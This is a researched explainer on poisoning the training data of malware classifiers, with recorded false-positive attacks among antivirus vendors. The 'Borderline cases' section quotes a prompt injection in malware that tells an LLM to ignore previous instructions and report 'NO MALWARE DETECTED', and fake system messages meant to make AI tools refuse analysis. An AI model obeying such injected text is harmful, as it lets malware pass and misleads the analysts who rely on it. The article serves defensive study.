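# Poisoning attacks on malware classifiers trained on publicly sourced data, and what they suggest about self-driving cars and medical AI

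## How malware classifiers are trained on files that strangers submit

A malware classifier is a statistical model that learns from a large collection of labeled files to label new ones malicious or benign. Antivirus companies run these models on their customers' machines, often as the first check before a program starts. Some of the training files come from members of the public, who upload them to scanning services such as VirusTotal, which share them with the security industry. Attackers can upload files too, so they can try to teach a classifier something false, for instance that a certain kind of malware is harmless. Researchers call this poisoning the training data. The same concern applies to other systems that learn from data their makers do not fully control, including self-driving cars and medical AI.

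### Why companies need outside files

Commercial malware classifiers train on tens to hundreds of millions of files. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020), which describes a dataset built at the antivirus company Sophos, and *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) both give this figure. Malware is plentiful. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the company detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025. Goodware, or harmless software, is harder to collect in sufficient variety, because it includes programs that firms write for their own staff, many versions of each popular application, and identical source code that different compilers turn into different files. A classifier that was not trained on such files may mistake them for malware.

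An antivirus company sees many harmless programs on its customers' computers, but it often doesn't get copies of them. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) compared a year of VirusTotal's data with one large vendor's telemetry, the reports its software sends back from tens of millions of devices. In the one month with complete data from both, the telemetry covered 686.5 million files and VirusTotal 39.8 million. But the telemetry held only descriptions of the files, such as each file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), and nobody can train a model on a program's structure from its hash. Under 2% of the files that at least one engine flagged on VirusTotal appeared in the vendor's telemetry, so a company that relied only on its own customers would miss most of the malware circulating elsewhere.

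### From upload to data feed

Suppose a small developer has written a program that renames photographs in bulk and has obfuscated it, or scrambled its code so that rivals cannot easily copy it. Before release, the developer uploads the installer to VirusTotal to see whether any antivirus product flags it. VirusTotal began in 2004 and has belonged to Google since 2012. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service accepts files from anyone through a web page, a browser extension or an automated interface, and checks them with more than 70 antivirus scanners, or engines. Each engine returns its own verdict.

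Most engines combine several detection methods. The oldest is to match signatures, which are fixed patterns, such as a particular run of bytes, that analysts or automatic tools have taken from known malware. Matching signatures is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, but a modest change to the malware can defeat it. Dynamic analysis, which is slower, runs the program inside a virtual machine and records what it does. Static analysis examines the file without running it, and a static-feature classifier is a model trained to judge files from measurements made this way. Anderson and Roth (2018) concede in *EMBER* that no static method can be right about every possible program, but static analysis can stop a malicious file before it runs. For this reason, many commercial products use it as a first check, and researchers on poisoning pay attention to it.

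Suppose seven engines flag the installer. The developer and the companies that contribute engines see the seven verdicts, and paying customers may also get the file itself. The largest commercial channel is the file feed, a continuous stream of reports on everything the service analyses, which VirusTotal (2021) sells with a link to download each file. VirusTotal's *File intelligence feed* now delivers a new batch to licence holders every minute, and *Get a per-minute file feed batch* gives the delay as 60 minutes, so a stranger's installer is available to every subscriber about an hour after the upload. Van Liebergen and colleagues counted about a million new files a day in late 2021, and two thirds of the year's total were Windows programs.

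The contracts treat files and verdicts differently. VirusTotal's enterprise terms let customers use the files to improve security products, including products they sell, but forbid uses that compete with or hinder the antivirus industry. The 2021 brochure for the feed says more directly that nobody should use antivirus companies' verdicts to train machine-learning models that compete with those companies. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) required scanning companies to contribute an engine in order to receive the others' results, but still told vendors not to copy verdicts without scrutinizing them themselves.

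### How votes become a label

A classifier needs one label per file, but the installer has about 70 verdicts that disagree. The usual solution is to aggregate the verdicts into one label. Let *v* be the number of engines that flag a file. The simplest rule fixes a threshold *t* and labels the file malicious if *v* ≥ *t* and benign otherwise. A more cautious rule labels the file malicious if *v* ≥ *t*, labels it benign only if *v* = 0, and discards it otherwise.

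Researchers do not agree on *t*, the number of engines that must flag a file before it is labeled malicious. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. Of these, 50 took a single detection as enough, 15 required five or more, and two required 40. For EMBER, the dataset of 1.1 million Windows files that became the field's standard benchmark, Anderson and Roth labeled a file malicious only if more than 40 engines flagged it. For its 2025 successor, *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues required detections from five engines with no known relationship to one another, because some products license their scanning technology from the same supplier and their detections are therefore not independent.

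Suppose that four of the seven engines that flagged the installer share a supplier. The five rules below then give it three different fates.

| Rule | Malicious if | Benign if | The installer (7 engines, 4 of them related) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detection, the commonest choice in the survey by Zhu and colleagues | 1 or more | 0 | Malicious |
| Threshold in van Liebergen and colleagues | 4 or more | below 4 | Malicious |
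| Hypothetical single threshold of 10 | 10 or more | below 10 | Benign |
| EMBER2024, by Joyce and colleagues | 5 or more unrelated | 0 | Discarded |
| EMBER, by Anderson and Roth | more than 40 | 0 | Neither label |

The installer is harmless, so the two lowest thresholds mislabel it. Low thresholds can still be reasonable, because a high one produces clean labels by keeping only the malware that nearly everyone already recognises. Anderson and Roth call EMBER a relatively "easy" dataset for that reason. Zhu and colleagues tested thresholds against 356 files they had classified by hand, and recommend a fairly small one, below about 15. They found it very hard to choose a good threshold for obfuscated goodware like the installer. Across the whole feed, 47% of new files count as malicious at a threshold of one and 41% at a threshold of four, a difference of about 60,000 labels a day if a million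 files arrive daily.

Labels also change over time, as engine makers correct their mistakes and learn to detect new malware. Joyce and colleagues therefore fetched results again at least 90 days after each file first appeared, and called a file benign only if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. If all seven companies had withdrawn their detections by then, the installer would enter EMBER2024 as goodware. The later results also revealed 6,315 malicious files that every engine had missed at first, which the dataset keeps in a separate "challenge" set. Of the 115 papers in the survey, 104 used a single snapshot of scan results.

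Under this method, a benign label means that no engine flagged the file. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because engines can miss malware. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware that experts had described in technical reports, includes samples that no engine on VirusTotal detected. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a dataset of macOS files, requires additional signs of trust and provenance before an undetected file is marked as benign with high confidence. *MH-1M* (2025), by Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues, provides reports on 1.34 million Android apps and lets users set the threshold. It advises that one or two detections may be a false alarm, while eight or more generally indicate real malware.

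### From file to numbers to model

A company or researcher with a labelled file next reduces it to a list of measurements, called features. In EMBER these include the file's size, the functions it imports from Windows, the properties of its internal sections, the frequency of each byte value, and counts of readable text such as web addresses. One entry describes a file of 33,334 bytes that imports 41 functions and contains 170 strings of text. Because imported functions can have any number of names but the model's input must have a fixed length, a mathematical function assigns each name to one of 1,024 slots. The latest version of the scheme turns every Windows program into 2,568 numbers. These numbers define a point in a 2,568-dimensional feature space, where programs with similar measurements lie close together even if they behave differently.

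Training searches for a function *F* that gives high scores to points with malicious labels and low scores to the rest. EMBER's standard model uses gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and adds a little to the score, and each new tree is trained to reduce the remaining disagreement with the labels. The labels are the procedure's only evidence of which files are malicious, so if the installer enters the training set as malware, the trees will adjust to make files like it look malicious.

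Two other datasets recur in research on poisoning. SOREL-20M contains features for nearly 20 million Windows files, along with about 10 million disarmed malware samples. Harang and Rudd did not release the benign files because of possible intellectual-property claims. Drebin, from 2014, covers Android apps. According to the lecture slides *Poisoning static malware classification*, the version that Severi and colleagues used has about 128,000 apps and 545,000 features. All of these datasets are much smaller than commercial training sets and become outdated quickly, but researchers still use the old ones. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), for example, uses a classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 files. Results on such models show how a learning method behaves, but they are only indirect evidence about a company's product.

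### Two kinds of error

The model can make two kinds of error once the company releases it to customers. A false negative is a malicious file that the model passes as harmless. The customer may have data stolen or a computer locked, and the antivirus company's reputation suffers. A false positive is a harmless file that the model flags as malicious. The customer loses a working program, and the developer of the photograph renamer loses customers who have just read that it is a virus. The developer has to seek a correction, because VirusTotal's *Contributors* disclaims responsibility for false positives and refers complaints to the company behind each engine.

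A model flags a file when its score *F*(*x*) is at least the cut-off *c*. Lowering *c* catches more malware but causes more false alarms. Since harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones on real computers, companies have to set *c* high. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce almost 700,000 false alarms if applied once to each of the 686.5 million files in the vendor's monthly telemetry, nearly all of them presumably harmless. The untuned EMBER2024 model detects 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is ten times too high for those detection tasks. It does much worse on the challenge set, which consists of files that the engines had missed.

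### Where an outsider has influence

The uploader controls the first input completely, deciding what is in the installer, how many variants of it to send, and when. Some dataset builders reduce this control a little, as Joyce and colleagues did by discarding near-duplicates that arrived in the same week, but public scanning services are meant to accept files from strangers.

An uploader can influence the second input, the label, only indirectly. The uploader has no vote among the 70 engines but does build the file they judge, and *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to a file can flip a verdict. The votes are also not independent, because vendors have long consulted one another's verdicts, a practice Kaspersky admitted to in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts rose and fell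 together over a year of daily scans, so ten engines that agree may represent far fewer than ten separate judgements.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of this data reaches commercial models. Severi and colleagues, two of whom did the work at the security company FireEye, describe a typical pipeline as combining many labelled files from third-party platforms with a small, vetted in-house collection. They do not attribute this pipeline to any particular product. Joyce and colleagues list customers' machines and exchange agreements between vendors as further sources. Companies generally do not publish how much of their data comes from each source, how they turn verdicts into labels, or what checks a file from a public feed must pass before they train on it. SOREL-20M is about as close as outsiders can get to a vendor's own labels, and Harang and Rudd say only that Sophos developed and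 validated those labels internally from multiple sources. It is also not public how strictly companies follow VirusTotal's ban on using other vendors' verdicts to train competing models. An attacker who uploads a file can see the engines' verdicts but cannot tell whether any company trains on it.

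## What poisoning is, and how it differs from evasion

Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model errs in a way the attacker wants. In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters a file until an already trained model misclassifies it. A malware author who rewrites a program until the classifier passes it has evaded the classifier. One who uploads hundreds of harmless files months earlier, so that the next version of the classifier will treat some feature they share as a sign of safety, has tried to poison it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction, placing poisoning during a model's training and evasion after its release.

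Poisoning is slower and less certain than evasion. An evader can often change a file that fails and try again the same day. A poisoner has to wait for a company to collect the files, label them and retrain, and may never learn whether any company did. But a successful poisoner may gain a way to get many different pieces of malware past the classifier, as Severi and colleagues point out. The damage is also harder to repair. A company can block an evasive file with a new signature, but to fix a poisoned model it has to find the planted files and retrain without them.

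### Accidents and natural change

A classifier can learn something false without any attacker. If a company trained on the output of the engines that wrongly flagged the harmless photograph renamer, its classifier would learn the same error. Poisoning is deliberate, which also affects where the errors fall. Accidental errors are spread over many kinds of file, though they are more common in obfuscated goodware, and learning methods cope fairly well with scattered errors. A poisoner puts misleading examples where they will change the model most.

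Software also changes over time as developers adopt new compilers and malware authors drop old techniques, so a classifier trained on last year's files becomes less accurate even if nobody has tampered with its data. Companies respond by retraining on recent files, which gives poisoners an opening. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) identifies classifiers retrained on data collected during use as natural targets. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors because normal sensor readings drift. An attacker can imitate the readings of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector later accepts a real attack as normal.

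Evasion can also corrupt training data, because malware that no antivirus engine detects may be labelled benign. This is poisoning if the malware's author wanted companies to train on the file, and an accidental labelling error if the author only wanted to avoid detection. The file may be identical in both cases, so an investigator needs other evidence of intent, such as a large batch of uploads that would serve no purpose except poisoning.

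### What the attacker wants

In an availability attack, the attacker degrades a model's overall accuracy, aiming to make it so unreliable that its owner stops using it. In a 2008 example that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Such attacks are usually detectable because the loss of accuracy appears in routine tests.

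A targeted attack changes how a classifier labels one chosen file, or a few. A rival of the photograph renamer's developer might want the next version of a classifier to flag only the renamer's installer, while a criminal group might want it to label one particular program as safe. The attacker does not need to alter the target file, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include it.

A backdoor attack trains the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present. The trigger may be a combination of feature values in a program or a patch of pixels in an image, as in BadNets, the 2017 attack that introduced the idea. The attacker adds examples with the trigger to the training data, then adds the same trigger to malware. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the files that the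 model later classifies.

| Attack | Does the attacker alter training data? | Does the attacker alter the file to be judged? | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | Yes | The model misjudges the altered file |
| General degradation | Yes | No | The model makes more errors of every kind |
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | No | The model misjudges one chosen file, or a few |
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes | The model misjudges any file that carries the trigger |

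The backdoor can be defined more exactly. Let *C*(*x*) be a clean model's verdict on a file *x*, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, and let *C*ₚ(*x*) be the poisoned model's verdict. Let *T*(*x*) be the same file with the trigger added. In the ideal case, as Severi and colleagues define it, three conditions hold:

- *C*ₚ(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every ordinary file *x*.
- *C*(*T*(*x*)) = 1 for malware *x* that the clean model detects.
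- *C*ₚ(*T*(*x*)) = 0 for the same malware.

The first condition hides the attack from anyone who tests the model on ordinary files. The second requires that the trigger not fool a clean model, since otherwise the attacker could use it for evasion without poisoning anything. The third lets the attacker get malware past the poisoned model by adding the trigger. Real backdoors meet these conditions only approximately, because the poisoned model usually still catches some malware that carries the trigger.

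Severi and colleagues consider only attackers who want malware to look harmless. The opposite backdoor, with a trigger that makes harmless files look malicious, is possible in principle but less convenient. The attacker would have to get the trigger into other people's software, or choose a pattern that their software already contains.

### How the false lesson enters the data

The most direct method is label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels the planted examples, for instance by marking malware as benign. A handful of flipped labels can change how the classifier labels a single target, but reducing its overall accuracy may require flipping a large share of the training set. The attacker needs control over the labels, which might come from access to a company's database but does not come from uploading files to VirusTotal.

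In a clean-label attack, every planted example carries its correct label. The attacker uploads harmless programs that share an unusual feature. The engines correctly label them harmless, and the model learns to associate the feature with goodware. Vassilev and colleagues give submitting files to threat-intelligence platforms as one setting where this limit on the attacker is realistic. Clean-label attacks typically need more planted files than attacks that also change labels, but a company that rechecked every label by hand would find no errors among them.

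Label spoofing falls between these two methods. The attacker has no access to the labels but alters a file so that the labelling system mislabels it. For example, the attacker might add to a harmless program a fragment that several engines wrongly flag as malware. The training set then contains a false label, as it would after label flipping, but the company's own procedure produced it. The attack can fail if the engines correct their results before anyone trains on the file.

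### Why rare patterns are easy to poison

Suppose a classifier trains on 600,000 files, the size of EMBER's original training set. One pattern of feature values occurs in 100 of them, 40 benign and 60 malicious, so it is weak evidence of malware. An attacker then contributes 600 harmless programs that contain the pattern. Now 640 of the 700 files with the pattern, or 91%, are benign. The attacker's files make up about 0.1% of the training set, and every label is correct.

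More generally, if *b* benign and *m* malicious files carry a pattern and the attacker adds *k* benign ones, the benign share becomes

(*b* + *k*) / (*b* + *k* + *m*).

The benign share in this formula depends on how many files already carry the pattern, not on the size of the whole training set. Rare patterns therefore give an attacker the most influence per planted file. If the pattern had occurred in 40,000 benign and 60,000 malicious files, the same 600 additions would have raised the benign share from 40% to only 40.4%. To reach 91%, the attacker would have needed to add 600,000 files, as many as the original training set contained.

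Honest errors do less harm because they are spread across the data. If 600 wrong labels were scattered at random over the 600,000 files, the 100 files with the rare pattern would have, on average, 0.1 wrong labels among them.

A real classifier uses many features of a file, so the trigger has to outweigh everything else that makes the attacker's malware look malicious, such as suspicious imports and oddly built sections. Suppose the rest of the file favours "malicious" by 1,000 to 1. After the poisoning, the pattern favours "benign" by 640 to 60, or about 11 to 1, which is far too little. But if the 600 planted programs each carry three such patterns, and the model multiplies the evidence from each pattern as though they were independent, the three together favour "benign" by about 1,200 to 1, which is just enough. This is one reason triggers usually combine several features.

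Decision trees and neural networks do not simply multiply evidence, and they may not learn the pattern at all. The EMBER model that Severi and colleagues attacked had 100 trees with 31 end points each, so training could leave out a pattern found in 700 files in favor of thousands of others. If the planted programs already look harmless in every other respect, the model can classify them correctly without the pattern and is unlikely to learn it. The attack works best where few other files lie nearby in feature space, or where the model is unsure. In the experiments by Severi and colleagues, the best attack needed 1,500 planted files, or 0.25% of the training set, to make the model miss more than half of the triggered malware it had previously caught. That is more than in the toy example, but still a very small share.

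A rare combination of values also has a drawback for the attacker, because a defender can more easily notice several hundred files that share it. Severi and colleagues therefore also tested triggers made from combinations that were already common in goodware. These blend in better, but the poisoned files have less influence on the classifier because more existing files share the combination.

### Early attacks, 2006 to 2014

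The first known poisoning attack, according to Vassilev and colleagues, dates from 2006 and involved worms, malicious programs that spread themselves from computer to computer. A system called Polygraph collected suspicious network traffic and extracted the byte strings that worm messages had in common, to use as a signature. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, describes a worm that sends a decoy message along with each copy of itself. The decoy resembles that copy but lacks the bytes the worm needs to break in. The system that collects suspicious traffic cannot tell the two apart and stores both as worm traffic, so this was an early form of label spoofing. Polygraph then tends to build signatures from strings that a copy shares only with its own decoy, and these signatures do not match later copies.

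Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate at least 80% noise, meaning irrelevant traffic among the suspicious messages. Perdisci and colleagues found that 50% deliberate noise was enough to defeat it, which an attacker can produce by sending one decoy with each copy of the worm. They had to test their own reimplementation because the original software was not public, but their result still clearly shows that how well a system handles accidental noise is a poor guide to whether it can withstand an attack.

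More accurate labelling would stop the decoys, but *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, also 2006) showed that it would not stop all poisoning. In their attack, every planted example is a real worm with a correct label. The early copies all contain several hundred irrelevant features, and the system builds a signature that requires every one of them. The worm then drops one feature, and the signature fails until the system has seen a new copy and issued an update. Then the worm drops another. In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers, an ordinary shape-changing worm infected 4,990 before a correct signature stopped it, while a worm using this attack infected 330,000. Newsome and colleagues also attacked a statistical learner of the kind used in spam filters, and could force its owner to choose between blocking some legitimate traffic and missing every copy of the worm.

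Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a widely used type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. They trained it to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, from 100 images. They then took an image from one class, gave it the other class's label, and altered it in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors. In the runs they presented, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabelled image did much less damage before the alterations, so most of the harm came from the alterations and not from the wrong label alone. The attacker knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues admit is generally unrealistic. They named online malware collections as a place where attackers could plant data in practice.

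Poisoning does not require labels. Antivirus analysts use clustering to group similar malware, which helps them recognise new families and generate signatures. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups programs by what they do when they run. They kept the malicious actions in malware samples and added irrelevant ones chosen to disrupt the grouping of all the other samples. When the altered samples made up 3% of the data, the clusters became largely useless. They again assumed a worst case, in which the attacker knew the data and the tool's settings, but they described delivering the samples through an ordinary upload to a public service such as VirusTotal.

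### Borderline cases

Some antivirus analysts now give suspicious programs to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and ask what the code does. In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program, named Skynet by its author, to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text inside the program instructing such a model to ignore its previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". Hiding instructions in material that a model has been asked to process is called prompt injection. It failed on both OpenAI models that Check Point tried, o3 and GPT-4.1, which continued their analysis.

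SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a more elaborate example from a year later, Mac malware containing 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI tool abandon or refuse its analysis. SentinelLABS links the malware to North Korea. Paganini (2026), in *macOS.Gaslight*, reported that a sample had been on VirusTotal since 22 May and that static engines still did not detect it in late June.

Check Point classes the Skynet text as evasion, which is right for both programs. The text is part of the file being judged and doesn't change the model's training, so it doesn't affect how the model judges the next file. But the same text could also poison a classifier if a company uses the AI tool's verdicts to label its training data. If the text caused the tool to classify a malicious program as harmless, the program would enter the training set as goodware, which is a form of label spoofing.

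False information that a chatbot looks up is a similar case. Many chatbots search a collection of documents or the web and add what they find to the user's question before answering. An attacker can make the chatbot repeat a false claim by planting documents in the collection, and sometimes one is enough. Security researchers often call this "knowledge base poisoning", but Vassilev and colleagues classify it as prompt injection because it doesn't change the model. Removing the document ends the problem, whereas a model that has trained on the document may keep the error after the document is gone. A false web page can mislead a chatbot that looks it up and also poison a model if a developer later includes the page in training data.

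Signatures that a company produces by a fixed rule are the hardest case to classify. Suppose a company automatically creates a signature for any file that several other engines flag. An attacker submits a junk file that combines code from a popular harmless program with something those engines detect. If the signature happens to match the harmless code, the company's product will flag the popular program. The 2013 attack on Microsoft was of this general kind. Newsome and colleagues treat automatic signature generation as a form of learning, and in a broad sense this attack is poisoning too, because the planted data causes errors on files the attacker never submitted.

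An incident of this kind is still not the poisoning of a malware classifier, because a fixed rule may turn a single file into a signature, while a statistical model weighs each file against hundreds of thousands of others. The incident proves that planted files can get into a company's detection process, but it is weak evidence about how many would be needed to mislead a trained model.

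## Recorded attacks on antivirus companies' data

The earliest evidence that planted files can mislead antivirus companies comes from experiments that a magazine and some of the companies ran between 2009 and about 2012. When one company flagged a harmless file, others often flagged it too. In the same period, unknown people were sending doctored files to several companies, and in March 2013 some of those files led Microsoft's antivirus software to treat a printer installer as malware.

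### False verdicts that spread from company to company

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged the file, according to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site. Because the file was harmless, most of the other companies had presumably copied the detection from Kaspersky or one another.

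Magazine comparisons of antivirus products encouraged companies to copy each other's detections. A tester with hundreds of thousands of files could not examine each one, and often counted a file as malware because several scanners flagged it. A company that correctly judged a harmless file safe could then lose marks for not flagging it. ESET, a rival of Kaspersky, mentioned a test that counted a file as malicious if four or more scanners detected it.

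In January 2010 Kaspersky repeated the magazine's experiment on a larger scale for journalists visiting Moscow. It created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for 10 of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days other companies were flagging all 10, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file. The other 10 files served as a comparison, since a company that flagged those too could not have been copying Kaspersky, but Kaspersky's account on Securelist gave no results for them. Kaspersky did concede there that some of the false detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, rules that flag a file for looking unusual.

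Later accounts mix up the two experiments. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, reported that the magazine had created ten files, but it had created one. Reuters reported that year that Kaspersky had created ten, leaving out the ten others that Kaspersky created but did not flag.

ESET, whose own product had flagged none of the files, thought Kaspersky had made too much of its result. Several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten files. At least one had marked them all as "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner, which ESET considered defensible for a short time. ESET also pointed out that a VirusTotal report shows verdicts at a single moment, so a company might have copied a verdict and withdrawn it once an analyst had looked at the file. But ESET also passed on an observation that at least two products had apparently begun to flag a trivial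 program that someone had built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. ESET raised the possibility that the fake detections had caused this, which would mean the error had spread to a file that nobody had planted. Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and David Harley of ESET then agreed in a joint statement, Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, that false positives do cascade between companies and can seriously bias tests.

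There are much more detailed records of how antivirus engines classified a harmless program from Panda Security a few weeks after Kaspersky's demonstration. Panda had published the program so that customers could check their connection to its servers, and deliberately flagged it so that they would see an alert. On 11 March 2010 the only other engine to flag it was Symantec's, which marked it as suspicious because few people had it. On 20 March Kaspersky's engine misidentified it as Bredolab, a real but unrelated malware family. Over the next eight weeks 22 more engines flagged it, 14 of them under the name Bredolab. Fortinet and Quick Heal also kept "djl", the code Kaspersky had given to this supposed variant.

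So many companies probably did not arrive at the same wrong name independently. Three of the 22 engines were McAfee's, though, and others may have shared technology, so the engines did not make 22 separate decisions. Panda also noted that the products people install have further checks, such as lists of known good programs, which might have prevented an alarm on a customer's computer. Kaspersky removed its detection by early June. Panda did not establish how Kaspersky had made the original mistake, but the case shows that Kaspersky, which had complained about copying, could also accidentally introduce a false detection for others to copy.

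Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, ran a similar test in 2012 or earlier. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified harmless files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all the products flagged them a week later. The detections spread even though Dr.Web had never flagged the files itself. This account depends on Sharov's memory several years later.

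The magazine's file had more than 20 detections, so it would count as malicious under most of the rules researchers use to combine antivirus verdicts into training labels. EMBER2024's requirement of unrelated engines would not necessarily help, because a company can copy a rival it has no business ties with. Waiting for the verdicts to settle can make the label worse, as with Panda's program, which had two detections in the second week of March and about 25 by the middle of May.

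### Microsoft's false alarms of March 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging three legitimate programs: an installer for a Brother printer, a service from Epson, and a utility called File Scout. Jia and Batchelder of Microsoft reported in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (2013) that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Their conference slides give more detail and are still the fullest public account of the attacks from these years.

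The cause was a set of harmless programs that someone had doctored and submitted the day before. Each contained fragments of the signatures that Microsoft and other companies used. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, counted about 300 such files between 6 March and 12 April. The sender had uploaded them to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Microsoft had never seen any of them on a customer's computer.

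Batchelder and Jia described only fragments of signatures in the doctored files, placed where a file normally holds icons and similar data, although Reuters later described the files as legitimate programs with "bad code" jammed into them. The fragments were enough to make many companies flag the files and pass them on to others. Microsoft's automated system mistook the files for obfuscated malware and generated signatures from the harmless part of each file. The signatures were designed to catch related files as well as exact matches. The genuine printer installer contained the same harmless code, so the signature matched it too.

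From 29 April the attacker changed methods and sent about 2,000 junk files that were not working programs, again through Tor. Batchelder and Jia believed the attacker was looking for weaknesses in another type of signature, which identified a file by a short checksum, a number computed from its contents. Two different files can have the same short checksum. One junk file produced a signature that also matched VisualBoyAdvance, a harmless program that imitates a handheld games console. Microsoft called this an "almost" false positive. This technique would have let the attacker choose which harmless program Microsoft's customers lost.

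Two of the crafted files turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, a German laboratory that compares antivirus products. According to Andreas Marx of AV-Test, they probably arrived through services that collected files from antivirus companies and passed them on to testers and other companies. Testers selected their samples but ultimately trusted the companies that supplied them. A product that correctly ignored the two junk files might therefore have scored worse, which gave its maker a reason to flag them.

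Batchelder and Jia interpreted the whole campaign as reconnaissance, meant to learn which files Microsoft accepted, whose verdicts it trusted and when it created each kind of signature. They searched three months of records for signs that anyone had used this knowledge to target a particular program, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. Microsoft changed how it generated signatures and stopped giving automatic credit for some other companies' detections.

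The attack misled a signature generator rather than a trained model, but it showed that a stranger could get thousands of crafted files into the sharing network and that large companies would act on some of them. In a modern training set of 10 million files, 2,000 would be only 0.02%, less than a tenth of the 0.25% that Severi and colleagues needed in their best laboratory attack. A rare pattern might need a smaller share, but nobody has published a test on a commercial model trained on that many files.

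### What AVG, Avast and Kaspersky reported

Other companies described similar attacks in much less detail. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, a former chief technology officer of AVG, told Reuters that his company had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for about four years. The last wave came at the beginning of 2013, and the attacks stopped after AVG introduced special filters and improved its detection engine. Avast employees found many doctored network drivers (small programs that let a computer use its network hardware) in versions for different languages. Ondrej Vlcek, Avast's chief operating officer, suspected that skilled malware writers had made them to amuse themselves by tricking the industry.

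Kaspersky reported that in November 2012 an "unknown third party" tricked it into flagging legitimate files from the Steam gaming platform and the internet companies Tencent and Mail.ru. In VentureBeat's *Kaspersky CEO false positives affected us too*, Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder and chief executive, called this part of a coordinated attack on the industry. The company later declined to give Reuters copies of the samples, so outsiders cannot compare them with the files Microsoft received.

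Representatives of the leading companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to exchange information and agree on a response, during the conference where Batchelder and Jia gave their talk. No company publicly identified an attacker. Batchelder had told his staff not to try, because he thought fixing a system that relied on trust mattered more.

### The accusations against Kaspersky

On 14 August 2015 Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees accused the company of staging such attacks itself. They said it had tricked rivals into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. According to them, the company wanted to gain market share and punish competitors that copied its detections, and it assigned researchers for weeks or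 months at a time to work out how to fool rivals' products. The method they described, doctoring a common program so that rivals would flag the original too, resembles what happened to Microsoft.

Both former employees spoke anonymously, and neither would describe any particular attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. Batchelder declined to comment on whether Kaspersky had any role.

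Kaspersky denied the accusations in a statement on 14 August 2015, calling the accusers disgruntled and saying it had never run a secret campaign to cause false positives at other companies. It described the 2010 test as a single experiment with 20 useless files, which it had made public afterwards. Eugene Kaspersky also called the allegations false and mocked the reliance on unnamed informants in a post on his personal blog, *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015). Sharov, who had no commercial reason to defend a rival, told KrebsOnSecurity he wasn't sure that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone. He also questioned the timing of the accusations, which came as relations between Russia and the United States were getting worse.

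Two weeks later Reuters published extracts from emails that it attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. In July 2009 he had apparently written of a growing desire to "smack them with their falses", referring to AVG, which he accused of poaching his staff. That October he apparently wrote that his company would definitely use a method called "rubbing out", which former employees told Reuters meant causing false positives. Reuters acknowledged that the emails did not confirm that anyone had attacked AVG.

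The same October email referred to an earlier success against a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003. A former Kaspersky employee identified the competitor as Jiangmin, then one of China's largest antivirus companies. According to an unnamed Chinese expert who had worked with both companies, Kaspersky put fake detections into its own product in China, knowing that Jiangmin would copy them and cause trouble for Jiangmin's customers. Jiangmin's general manager declined to comment. Unlike the attack on Microsoft, this alleged trick would not have required Kaspersky to plant any files, and it would have harmed only companies that copied Kaspersky's detections.

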